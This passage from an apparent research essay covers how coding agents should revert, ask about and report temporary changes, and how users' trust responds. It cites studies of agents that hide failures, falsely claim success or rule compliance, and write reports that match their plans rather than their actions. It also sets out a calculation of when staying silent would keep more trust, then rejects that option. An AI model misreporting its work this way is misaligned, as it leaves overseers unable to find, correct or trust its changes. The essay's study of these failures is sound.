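| A Juniper network device waits for an administrator to confirm a new configuration (`commit confirmed`) | The old configuration returns after 10 minutes, unless the administrator chose another time | The change may have cut off the administrator's own connection |
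| *zag-cli*, a program for running coding agents, asks "Keep sandbox? [Y/n]" after an interactive session | The program waits, and pressing Enter keeps the sandbox | Removing the sandbox could destroy work |

In the first two systems, a faulty change can prevent the user from answering, so a missing answer is a sign that something is wrong. But a developer who doesn't answer an agent is usually just away from the desk. A countdown is still useful for the firewall rule, because the old value is safer and the developer can easily switch the rule off again. Yan recommends a similar design for reversible actions, which go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels them.

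In *zag-cli*, any answer except "n" or "no" keeps the sandbox, even a typo. This protects the user's work, but people who always press Enter will accumulate sandboxes. The prompt shows only the sandbox's name, not its size or whether it holds unsaved work. When it keeps a sandbox, the program prints the command for resuming the session. If removal fails, the program reports the failure but still deletes its record linking the session to the sandbox, which makes the leftover sandbox harder to find.

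With the server's limit, neither outcome is safe for the colleagues who use it. This is another reason for the agent to ask before making the change, because it can then leave the limit as it is if the user doesn't answer.

A language model does nothing while it waits for a reply, so the harness or the operating system has to run the countdown. When the countdown ends, the program running it should compare the current value with the change log before it restores anything, as the agent would.

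### Unattended runs

Many agents work overnight or as part of an automatic process, with nobody to ask. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code normally stops and asks the user. In a run without a user interface, it ends the process instead. Ending the process prevents further harm, but any temporary changes not yet reverted stay in place. Auto mode's classifier checks the agent's actions, so it doesn't catch a firewall rule that the agent fails to turn back on.

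The user can settle most questions before the run starts. For the database example, two sentences would be enough: "You may upgrade libraries while you look for the fault, but go back to the old versions unless the fix needs the new ones. Don't change anything on the test server." A rule that tells the agent to ask doesn't help when it is working at night and nobody is there to answer. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

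The agent will still meet cases that nobody foresaw. It can then do the following:

1. Avoid the change if it would affect other people or be hard to undo, and look for another way to test the same idea.
2. If the change is safe to make, choose its fallback in advance and write it in the change log, for example "restore 4.1 at the end".
3. Save any open question with the old and current values, and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.
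4. Run the cleanup even if the task fails. The harness should do this from the log if it has to stop the agent.
5. When the answer arrives, read the item again before acting on it.

The last step matters because the developer may answer hours later. If somebody has changed the item since the agent asked, the answer no longer applies and the agent needs to ask again.

### Good and bad questions for the library and the server

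A poor question can lead even an attentive developer to choose wrongly. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given enough information for a decision. The prompts typically showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Salerno and colleagues add that a prompt should make clear whether the user can undo the action.

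| Change | Bad question | Good question |
|---|---|---|
| (b) Library, at the end | "Run `pip install dbclient==4.1`? [Y/n]" | "While looking for the fault, I upgraded the database library from 4.1 to 4.3, along with two libraries it needs. The fix passes the test with the old and the new versions. Which do you want to keep? If you don't answer by 16:00, I'll go back to the old ones. You can install the new ones again at any time." |
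| (d) Server's limit, before the change | "I need to adjust the server configuration. Continue?" | "May I raise the connection limit on the shared test server from 30 to 120 seconds for about ten minutes? I want to see whether the server gives up too early. This affects everyone who uses it. If you don't answer, I'll leave the server alone and check other causes." |
| (d) Server's limit, at the end | "Clean up temporary changes?" | "At 14:21 I raised the connection limit on the shared test server from 30 to 120 seconds. The fix doesn't need this. Should the limit go back to 30, or does somebody now need 120? Going back could interrupt a colleague's job. If you don't answer, I'll leave it at 120 and list it in my final report." |

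The bad question about the library doesn't mention that the agent upgraded it, so a developer could approve the command without realising there was a choice. The good question requires the developer to name a version instead of just saying "yes". This takes slightly longer but makes a reflexive reply less likely.

The agent has to test the fix with both versions of the library before it can ask the developer a good question about whether to keep the upgrade. If the fix fails with 4.1, the agent has to say so, because the developer would then have to choose between keeping the upgrade and having the agent rewrite the fix.

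## Reporting what was left, and whether people notice

Some temporary changes may still be in place after the agent has reverted what it safely can and asked about the rest. For example, the developer may not have answered the question about the server's limit, or the agent may have lost access before it could restore the old value. The change then stays until somebody reads about it in the end-of-task report or finds it some other way.

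The report helps only if the agent lists the change and the developer reads that line. As a hypothetical example, if agents listed 80% of leftover changes and developers read half of those lines, developers would learn of only 40% of the changes.

### What a useful report contains

For each change still in place, a useful report gives the item changed, its old and new values, the reason for the change, the consequence of leaving it, and a one-step way to undo it. In the original example, the agent stopped with all four changes in place. A vague final message might have been: "The connection test passes now. I fixed a mistake in the code that opens the connection and adjusted a few settings while debugging." This is true, but the developer couldn't use it to find or undo any of the changes.

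A useful report could open with the same news about the test and continue: "Four temporary changes are still in place. The test passed with all of them, and I haven't rerun it without them."

| Item | Old → new | Why I changed it | If you leave it | To undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Firewall rule "db-out" on your computer | On → off | To see whether it blocks the connection | The traffic it used to block can get through | `write_rule db-out on` |
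| 2. Connection limit on the shared test server | 30 → 120 seconds | To see whether the server gives up too early | Slow connections stay open up to four times as long, for everyone | `set_limit 30 --only-if 120` |
| 3. Database library and two libraries it needs | 4.1, 2.0, 1.7 → 4.3, 2.2, 1.8 | The old version might have had a bug | The program may behave differently on your colleagues' computers | `pip install -r old-versions.txt` |
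| 4. Scratch scripts print_error.py and retry.py | Absent → new files | To print the full error and repeat the connection attempt | Clutter; neither script is running | `trash scratch/print_error.py scratch/retry.py` |

The commands for the firewall and the server are made up. The firewall rule comes first because leaving it off weakens a protection without any visible sign, and the server's limit comes next because it affects other people. A developer who reads only the first line will still see the most dangerous change. The command for the server works only if the limit is still 120 seconds, so it can't overwrite a colleague's later choice. The sentence about the test is there so the developer knows that the fix may depend on one of the changes.

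If the agent has already cleaned up, it should list what it reverted or deleted separately from what is still in place. It should include deletions because the user may have wanted the data. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), which tests systems that monitor agents, gives the example of an agent that, during a session cleanup, deletes saved data the user may need.

If nothing is left, the agent should say so and name what it compared, for example "All five entries in my change log are back at their old values." Otherwise the developer can't tell whether the machine is clean or the agent forgot to list what was left. Somebody also has to tell the colleagues who use the server what the report says about it.

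Existing report forms can cover much less. amplihack's *Cleanup Agent*, a published set of instructions for an agent that cleans up after coding tasks, includes a form that lists the number of files added, modified and deleted, and the reason each file was removed or moved. The form has no field for a changed setting, an old value or an undo step. The agent uses the project's Git status to find what needs cleaning up, so in the database example it could report "CLEAN" while the firewall rule was off and the server's limit was still 120 seconds.

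### Missing reports and missing items

An agent may write no report. For models that skip their summaries, Anthropic offers developers a one-line instruction asking for a quick summary after a task that uses tools. But an agent can summarise its work without mentioning what it left behind. A more specific instruction would be: "End by listing every file, setting, package and running program that you changed and haven't put back, with its old value."

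The default also differs between models. Claude Opus 5 writes longer responses than its predecessors. Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates between tool calls, so its final message may be the developer's first chance to learn about the firewall rule.

Even when an agent writes a final message, it leaves out most of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final messages from 5,115 real coding sessions with logs of the agents' actions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message contained four claims. On average, the messages referred to 9.4% of the actions. Messages were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete message is only weak evidence of a problem with the code.

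A message with 59 items would be too long, and many actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. The study doesn't show how many of the omitted actions left something in place, but an agent that makes only four claims, about the fault, the fix and the test, can easily leave out a firewall rule.

Agents also omit or misstate things that reflect badly on their work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hit an obstacle, hid the failure and took unrequested actions without reporting them. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 runs in which open models had broken a workplace rule to finish a task. In 60 of those runs, the final report falsely stated that the model had followed the rule.

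You can't learn much about how a model reports its mistakes by asking it. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models described their typical behaviour, and in 96.4% of answers they claimed to admit mistakes explicitly. In actual tasks, they did so 22.9% of the time.

### Claims that don't match the work

Several studies have measured how often agents' messages are wrong, but they counted different things. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims in 435 work reports against the session records. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes) matched the code.

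*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) classified the closing messages of customer-service agents that had failed their task. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected episodes in which developers objected to something a coding agent had done.

| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports | 37.2% contained at least one false or unsupported claim |
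| Gong and colleagues | 23,247 pull requests | 1.7% had a description that clearly didn't fit the code |
| Advani | 1,730 failed customer-service runs | 35.6% ended with a claim of success |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes with an objection | 22.6% involved misreported status |

The difference between 37.2% and 1.7% probably comes mostly from the studies' definitions. Yang and colleagues counted a report if even one claim went beyond the records, such as a miscounted list or an unproven technical explanation. Gong and colleagues looked for clear mismatches using an automatic score, which found 55% of the mismatches that people had marked by hand in a test sample. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally fit their code. But a claim about a firewall rule concerns the machine rather than the code, so 37.2% is the more relevant figure, although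 it covers claims of every kind.

The studies of real coding sessions also overlap. Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share, as did Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. Tang and colleagues relied on it partly. The SWE-chat sessions date from early 2026, and the models in Advani's study, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no newer. Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often over time, but a growing share of the objections concerned misreported status.

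#### Restorations claimed but not done

None of these studies counted false claims of cleanup. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 110 of them, the agent had said something was complete or entirely correct when a part was missing or a problem remained. The agent had misstated whether or when it took an action, or what the action changed, in only 13. If false cleanup reports follow the same pattern, agents will say "I've reverted all my changes" after forgetting one much more often than they will claim a restoration they never attempted.

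An agent can also check the wrong thing. In one of these cases, an agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check that had passed was for the previous version. An agent could make a similar mistake by seeing that the firewall as a whole is active and reporting that the rule is back on.

In other cases, the agent reports a result without taking the step that would produce it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an agent that reported "All tests pass" after only searching the test files. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the remote server when it had only checked their status.

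They also found that reports drift towards the agent's plan when the agent departs from it. They turned the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* of each session into sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running a command. Let LCS(*R*, *X*) be the length of the longest series of actions that occurs in the same order in *R* and *X*, and |*R*| the number of actions in the report. Their repair index is

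(LCS(*R*, *P*) − LCS(*R*, *L*)) / |*R*|.

A positive value means the report resembles the plan more than the work. Suppose an agent planned to read, write and run. It only read and ran, but it reported writing and running. Both reported actions match the plan and one matches the log, so the index is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Across 2,327 sessions the median was zero, but the index tended to be higher when the work departed further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55).

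This suggests how a report could falsely claim that a change was reversed. An agent that planned to switch the firewall rule off, run the test and switch the rule on again may report all three steps even though it forgot to do the last. But the index compares only types of action and their order, so it can't show that a particular claim is false.

Advani found that 45% of failed runs on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks ended with a false claim of success, compared with 3% on telecom tasks. The simulated customer could check the result independently only in the telecom tasks. Advani suggests independent checks as a defence, but the cause of the lower rate isn't certain, because only one setting allowed such checks and its tasks may differ in other ways.

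### Memory or the change log

An agent can write its report from whatever it still has of the conversation, or the harness can generate the list from the change log by rechecking every logged item and including those that aren't back at their baseline. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on leftover changes, but there is evidence on whether a model fills in a list of open items correctly.

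Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave 100 artificial logs of an agent's work to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each log, the agent had sent a broad database query that the system accepted but never answered, and the user then asked a question that only this query's results could answer. The model had to reply and attach a structured record, which had a section where it could list open items or declare that none remained.

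The model declared that nothing was open in 71 of the 100 cases, and in 70 in a second run. The missing result appeared in the record in only 29 and 30 cases, though this was better than the 5 and 6 with a simpler form that had no section for open items. When Rocchia changed the logs so that the result did arrive, the model declared that nothing was open in 99 and 100 cases.

A declaration that "nothing is open" is therefore weak evidence. Suppose half of all tasks have an open item. Based on the first run's results, the declaration would lower the chance of an open item only from 50% to 71/(71 + 99), or about 42%.

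The model did much better when asked directly whether any tool call had left missing or unreturned data. It answered yes for all 110 logs that Rocchia tested this way, although a model that always said yes would have scored the same. Adding "Be honest in your response" to the original request cut the share of answers that omitted the problem from 73% to 9%, but most answers that mentioned it still used the old data and only added a caveat.

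The record also didn't reveal problems that the answer left out. All 30 records in the second run that mentioned the missing result came with an answer that mentioned it too. In all 70 cases where the answer left the problem out, so did the record. If an agent doesn't mention the firewall rule in its prose, a list in the same message will probably omit it too. These results come from one model at a low reasoning setting, and Rocchia had designed the form for his own software.

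Another option is to have a second model check the report against the session records. Yang and colleagues built such a checker with GPT-6 Astra and gave it the types of error they had found. It detected 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the model was given the same records but only a one-sentence request to find such claims, it detected 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. But the checker examines the claims in a report, so it would not detect that a report had left out the firewall rule.

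If the agent logged the change, a list generated from the log covers that case. It also prevents false claims that a rule was restored, because the harness reads the rule's current value instead of relying on the agent's account.

The model still has to supply the reason for a change and its consequence for the developer, because the harness can't. It should probably write the reason right after making the change. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents' notes on individual steps fitted the code slightly better than people's (0.72 compared with 0.68 on a similarity scale), but their summaries of a whole pull request fitted the individual notes slightly worse (0.86 compared with 0.88). The differences are small, but they favour collecting notes made along the way over reconstructing everything at the end.

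### Whether people read the report and check the changes

A complete and correct report helps only if someone reads it, and many developers rely on shortcuts instead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes some who treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. In the database example, the test passes with all four leftover changes in place, so relying on it would not reveal them.

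The end of a task is also a bad time to report leftover changes, because developers may be least inclined to read the list by then. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) found that software engineers working with a coding agent became less engaged as the task went on. The study had only four participants, so the pattern may not be general.

People who do read an agent's account may believe it too readily. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the first, 12 people used an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. On a harder task, working out the savings from annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts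 ended with a wrong answer.

The researchers then tried other ways to present the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. Participants who mistook a wrong answer for a right one often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Both findings are a reason to organise an end-of-task report by changed item rather than as a story of what the agent did.

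In the third study, 12 people used a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A tidy but incomplete table of leftover changes could have the same effect.

Reviews of pull requests provide more evidence on whether people notice, but it is less direct. Gong and colleagues found that reviewers accepted 28% of the pull requests with mismatched descriptions and 80% of the others. This gap is weak evidence that reviewers notice mismatches. More than half of the mismatched pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, and reviewers accepted only 3% of those, possibly because many were unfinished. Reviewers accepted 107 of the 172 mismatched pull requests from the other four agents (62%), either because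 they missed the mismatch or because they didn't mind it.

An agent probably won't correct a problem that the user doesn't notice. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in 1,504 of their episodes. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. The study included only episodes in which a developer had objected, so it would have missed problems that agents corrected before anyone complained.

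Checking late is also slow. Yang and colleagues report that when a user challenged a false or unsupported claim, dealing with it took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The average time was 12.7 minutes because a few cases took much longer.

#### Checking less when the agent is usually right

People may also stop reading reports because the earlier ones were fine. Researchers call this complacency, a familiar concern with older automation such as autopilots. For AI agents, the evidence is indirect. The engineers in Catalan and colleagues' study paid less attention as a task went on, and code reviewers approved more agent-written changes as they gained experience. But none of these studies varied how reliable the agent was, so they can't show that reliability itself made people check less.

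People can reasonably read reports less closely if 49 of 50 contain nothing that needs action. The agent can help by making the fiftieth look different. It can write a single line when everything is back at its baseline, and add a heading such as "Still changed" when it has something to list. This works only if the agent never puts harmless items under that heading just to be thorough.

At least one experienced user has stopped relying on the summary. In a survey reported in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a participant whose agent had gone beyond its task reported always reviewing the code changes before committing them. This habit would reveal the scratch scripts if they were in the project folder, but not the firewall rule or the server's limit.

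### Changes that show themselves and changes that don't

If an agent doesn't report a change it left behind, people discover it only if it causes a symptom. Some changes make something unavailable, and people notice when they next need it. For example, a program that the agent left running may still occupy a port, a numbered channel through which programs receive network traffic. The next program that needs the port fails to start, usually with an error message that includes the port number.

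Removing a restriction has no such effect. With the firewall rule off, everything that worked before still works, and some things may work better.

| Leftover change | What could reveal it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A program still occupying a port | Another program can't start | The next time somebody starts it |
| A silenced phone | Missed calls | Probably within a day |
| Scratch scripts in the project folder | Git lists them as new files | At the next commit |
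| An upgraded library | The program behaves differently on a colleague's computer | Perhaps weeks later |
| A longer connection limit on the test server | The server runs short of connections at a busy time | Perhaps never |
| A firewall rule switched off | A security check or an intrusion | Perhaps never |
| A private folder that every user can now open | A security check, or somebody misusing the access | Perhaps never |

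The times in the table are estimates based on how such systems normally work, not measurements. People can also notice a symptom without knowing its cause. If the test server runs short of connections in March, few people will suspect a connection limit that an agent changed in January. They may add a second server before anybody checks the limit.

Users of AI agents also tend to expect more severe failures to be harder to notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of failure, with 14 to 17 people rating each, and found a rank correlation of −0.61 between how severe a failure seemed and how noticeable people expected it to be. Bypassing or disabling a security control had one of the highest severity ratings, 4.24 out of 5, and was among the failures that people expected to miss.

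These ratings are opinions about short written scenarios, not measured detection rates. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated the security failure had experienced it. That number could be low because the failure is rare or because people don't notice it.

The same doubt applies to records of real sessions. Tang and colleagues found 1,372 episodes in which an agent had damaged code or another part of the system. Only 2.1% of these, about 29 episodes, involved the computer's environment or configuration. But the study counted only damage that a developer had complained about, so it would leave out a missing firewall rule that nobody noticed.

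None of these studies measured what share of leftover settings people eventually find, or how long it takes them. System administrators face a similar problem called configuration drift, in which unrecorded changes gradually move a machine away from its intended settings. A common remedy is to compare each machine with a recorded configuration at regular intervals. If the comparison runs every *T* hours and a change can happen at any time, the change goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average and *T* hours at most. With a daily comparison, the firewall rule would be off for about 12 hours instead of three months.

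This works only if the recorded configuration includes the rule and somebody acts on the alert. A developer's own computer often has no such record, but the agent's change log can serve as one for the items the agent changed. The harness could check those items the next morning and, if the firewall rule is still off, show the developer that line of the report again.

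## What each option does to user trust

A developer who discovers in March that the firewall rule is still off has to restore it and decide how much to rely on the agent afterward. That decision probably depends on what the agent did with the change, whether it told the developer, and how the developer found out.

### Trust and well-placed reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with automatic systems, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as closing the window without checking the settings. The two often go together, but a developer in a hurry may rely on an agent they don't trust.

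Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew didn't intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. So an option that raises trust isn't necessarily better. If an agent often fails to restore firewall rules, users should trust it less with cleanup.

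Trust can also be limited to one kind of task. A developer may have good reason to trust an agent to write code but no reason to trust it to clean up afterward. If the agent doesn't mention its temporary changes and they cause no noticeable problems, the developer may come to trust it to clean up even though it left the changes in place.

This is an inference, but it fits two observations. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a test of software that tracks people's trust while they use an AI system, participants didn't revise their trust on 16 of the 25 occasions when the system got worse. A fixed warning had almost no visible effect on its own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that developers tend to defer to agents in areas they don't know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

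More information improves calibration only if it is accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that research on older automation assumed a designer had decided what the display would show. An agent produces both the work and the account of it, so an unreliable agent may also give an unreliable account. This is another reason for the harness to generate the list of leftover changes from the change log.

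### How people want an agent to repair damage

The most detailed evidence on what people want from an agent's repairs concerns serious damage. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, used a language model to write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with plans for putting things right. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. From these explanations the researchers drew eight qualities of a good plan:

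- It deals with all the harm.
- It stays focused on the core problem.
- It is likely to work.
- It is quick to carry out.
- It prevents the problem from recurring.
- It avoids causing new harm.
- It communicates the problem and the solution well.
- It respects the user's choice.

The researchers then collected 1,130 judgments from 230 people, who rated two plans on these qualities and chose the better one. People favoured fast, narrowly targeted plans, even if they were less thorough or did less to prevent a recurrence. That would mean switching the one firewall rule back on rather than restoring the whole computer from a backup.

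The importance of communication varied with the situation. To measure this, Li and colleagues modelled the odds that a person would choose plan A over plan B. Let Δ be A's communication rating minus B's, and *t*ᵢ the share of the scenario devoted to topic *i*. One more point of Δ then adds

β + Σ γᵢ*t*ᵢ

to the logarithm of the odds, where β is the general weight of communication and γᵢ is the adjustment for topic *i*. The adjustment was +0.31 for scenarios about granting access to systems and −0.12 for scenarios about social media engagement. The difference is 0.43, and *e*^0.43 is about 1.5. An extra point for communication therefore multiplied a plan's odds by about 1.5 times as much in a scenario entirely about access as in one entirely about social media. Respect for the user's choice also mattered more in the access scenarios. A firewall rule controls access too, so the developer may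 particularly want to hear about it.

People often disagreed about which plan was better. Two people judged each of 130 pairs, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both plans were equally popular, this would mean that two people chose the same plan about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a real difference in values. Still, when a small model trained on these judgments chose among ten recovery plans, people preferred the result to the unaided agent's an estimated 67% of the time.

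The study covers repair after harm, not routine leftovers such as scratch scripts. Participants read about damage to someone else's system, and they rated plans rather than their trust in the agent.

### When the user discovers a silent revert

No experiment appears to have studied users who find out that an agent quietly reverted its own temporary change, but researchers have measured how trust changes when an agent acts without required approval.

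In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), 30 people read simulated week-long logs and rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 at three points. In one log, the user tells a scheduling agent to always ask before adding a study session or reminder. On Day 2 the agent asks. On Day 4 it adds both without asking and reports this immediately. The entries are correct and don't conflict with anything else in the calendar.

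The table shows how trust changed from one rating to the next across the logs. An agent went against the user's wishes if it acted without required approval or if it asked when the user had told it to go ahead.

| Agent's earlier action | Agent's next action | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| As the user wished | As the user wished | +0.17 |
| As the user wished | Against the user's wishes | −1.86 |
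| Against the user's wishes | As the user wished | +1.27 |
| Against the user's wishes | Against the user's wishes | −0.44 |

When the agent went against the user's wishes only once, in the middle of the week, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants rated the agent's final action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness, but their trust didn't fully recover. One explained that no major harm had resulted, but that the agent hadn't done things the way the user requested.

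The 1.86-point figure is not an estimate of the trust lost when a user discovers a silent revert, because the circumstances differ. In the database example, the developer never told the agent to ask before reverting, which should make the loss smaller. But the agent also never mentioned the revert, which should make it larger.

The loss of trust probably also depends on who else the change affects. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without showing the student the draft first. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk, including one who acknowledged telling the agent to send the email. Trust averaged 3.10 out of 5 for this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four.

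The students also considered the email task less successful than the others, so the missing confirmation may not explain the whole difference. The task's importance alone doesn't explain it either, because trust was 3.80 when the agent checked which file to submit for a grade. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students objected because the email reached another person and couldn't be unsent. If so, quietly restoring the shared server's limit would reduce trust more than quietly deleting a scratch script, particularly if the change interrupted a colleague's job.

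### When the user discovers a leftover change

In another of the five tasks, the agent planned a student's schedule and saved it to a file without saying so. Eight of the 20 students wrote that the file had surprised them, and one complained that the agent had "failed to mention" it. Even so, trust in this task averaged 3.85, about the same as when the agent looked up a payment deadline (3.90). A harmless leftover file doesn't seem to reduce trust much, though a small effect is possible because the study had no comparison group whose agent announced the file.

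No study appears to have measured trust after users discovered a more serious leftover, such as a disabled firewall rule. The effect probably depends on whether users think the agent forgot to re-enable the rule, a failure of competence, or hid the change, a failure of honesty.

Research on robots suggests that people forgive incompetence more easily than a lack of integrity. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment in which an apology helped when people blamed a robot's error on incompetence. In another experiment it cites, explanations that attributed a failure to the robot's integrity repaired trust the least.

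*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) provides evidence about deliberate deception. Some participants saw disclosures of an AI adviser's manipulative tactics, while a control group didn't. The disclosures most strongly affected ratings of the adviser's character. After the researchers told everyone the adviser's true incentive at the end, the people who had seen the disclosures still rated its advice 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations lower than the control group did. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups.

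A false claim of cleanup probably damages trust more than an incomplete report. If an agent forgets to remove a firewall rule but reports that everything is back to normal, the developer could easily mistake the oversight for deliberate deception. This may also reduce the developer's trust in other agents.

### When the agent asks many questions

An agent can also lose users' trust by asking too often. In one of the logs that Oh and colleagues tested, an agent repeatedly asks for approval after the user has told it to go ahead. A participant commented, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice".

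Still, people seem to tolerate a needless question better than an unauthorised action. In a second part of the study, participants chose between an agent that handled approval as the user wished but left its work slightly incomplete, and one that completed the work but handled approval wrongly. When the user required approval, 68.3% of choices went to the agent that asked. When the user had delegated the task fully, only 15.0% went to the agent that acted without asking. In the other 85%, participants accepted an unnecessary question in return for complete work.

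The timing and content of a question also matter. The preference for checks during a task, mentioned earlier, comes from *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025). Its 48 participants supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, either at several points chosen by a mathematical model or only at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the intermediate checks, and 39 participants preferred them. The experiment's main results concern preference and time rather than trust. In a preliminary study, one person said more frequent checks would increase their confidence in the agent, while another said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

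*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But supervision narrowed their attention, increased their mental effort and reduced their sense of control. Participants were frustrated when the agent chose among several valid options without consulting them, even though it asked before sensitive steps such as placing an order.

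*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) also found that agents can lose trust if they don't confirm what the user wants before going ahead with a task that depends on personal preferences. A developer might be similarly annoyed by an agent that asks permission to delete its own scripts but chooses which library version to keep without asking.

Asking first could also lead developers to trust the agent too much. A developer who approves every prompt by reflex may feel in control of the cleanup without having checked any of it. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

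### When the agent reports what it did

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that showing people more can raise trust. Its system, TaskVM, displays the values the user wants, the values that must not change and the current values in each application. It also shows which actions the user can undo, and a separate model checks the result from fresh screenshots. The researchers compared TaskVM with an ordinary chat window. All 37 participants used both, and the agent's recorded work was the same in each case.

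| Measure | TaskVM | Chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Feeling able to correct and redirect the agent, from 1 to 7 | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Average confidence in answers about the task's state | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Sets of answers that were entirely correct | 57.1% | 45.0% |
| People who used the rollback function | 11 | 2 |
| Successful interventions by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |

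The gap between confidence and accuracy was about half as large with TaskVM, which suggests better calibration. But each accuracy figure rests on only about 20 sets of answers, so the difference could be due to chance. People trusted the agent more with TaskVM, but they were no more successful at correcting its course. TaskVM combined disclosure, independent checks and rollback, so the experiment can't show how much a report would achieve alone.

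Disclosure can also lower trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who didn't. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* adds that softer wording, such as a note that a person had reviewed the AI's output, didn't prevent the loss. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. These experiments concern people rather than agents, and using AI isn't necessarily a fault, so they are only an analogy for an agent reporting a change it left in place.

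In these experiments, disclosure lowers trust, but concealment lowers it more once somebody finds out. Honesty still doesn't always preserve more trust, because the user may never discover the change. Let *d* be the trust an agent loses by admitting a leftover change, *e* the trust it loses if the user discovers the change, and *q* the chance of discovery. An agent that stays silent loses *q* × *e* on average, so silence preserves more trust whenever *q* < *d*/*e*. For example, if an agent loses half a point of trust by admitting the change and one and a half if the user discovers it, silence preserves more trust when the chance of discovery is below one in three.

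The main reason for an agent to report a firewall rule it has left in place is that the developer needs to know about it. The agent would keep more trust by saying nothing, since nobody may ever notice the rule, but this would be overtrust, and the developer's computer would remain exposed.

The risk of discovery also grows over many tasks. If an agent leaves 20 temporary changes in place without reporting them, and the user has an independent 10% chance of discovering each one, the chance that the user discovers at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. They may then doubt all the agent's earlier work as well.

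Robot studies offer some guidance on how an agent should admit a mistake, but their results are mixed. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which a robot that accepted responsibility and apologised regained more trust than one that denied its error, and in some conditions denial did worse than saying nothing. Apologies, explanations and promises lost their effect as failures accumulated, and a broken promise reduced trust more than simpler kinds of repair did. An agent that has left the rule off should therefore not promise never to do it again, since it may well forget another one.

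In one experiment cited in *When Robots Say No*, blaming external factors repaired the most trust, but such an explanation may be misleading. For example, an agent could say that the test environment required it to switch a rule off, but this wouldn't explain why it never switched the rule back on.

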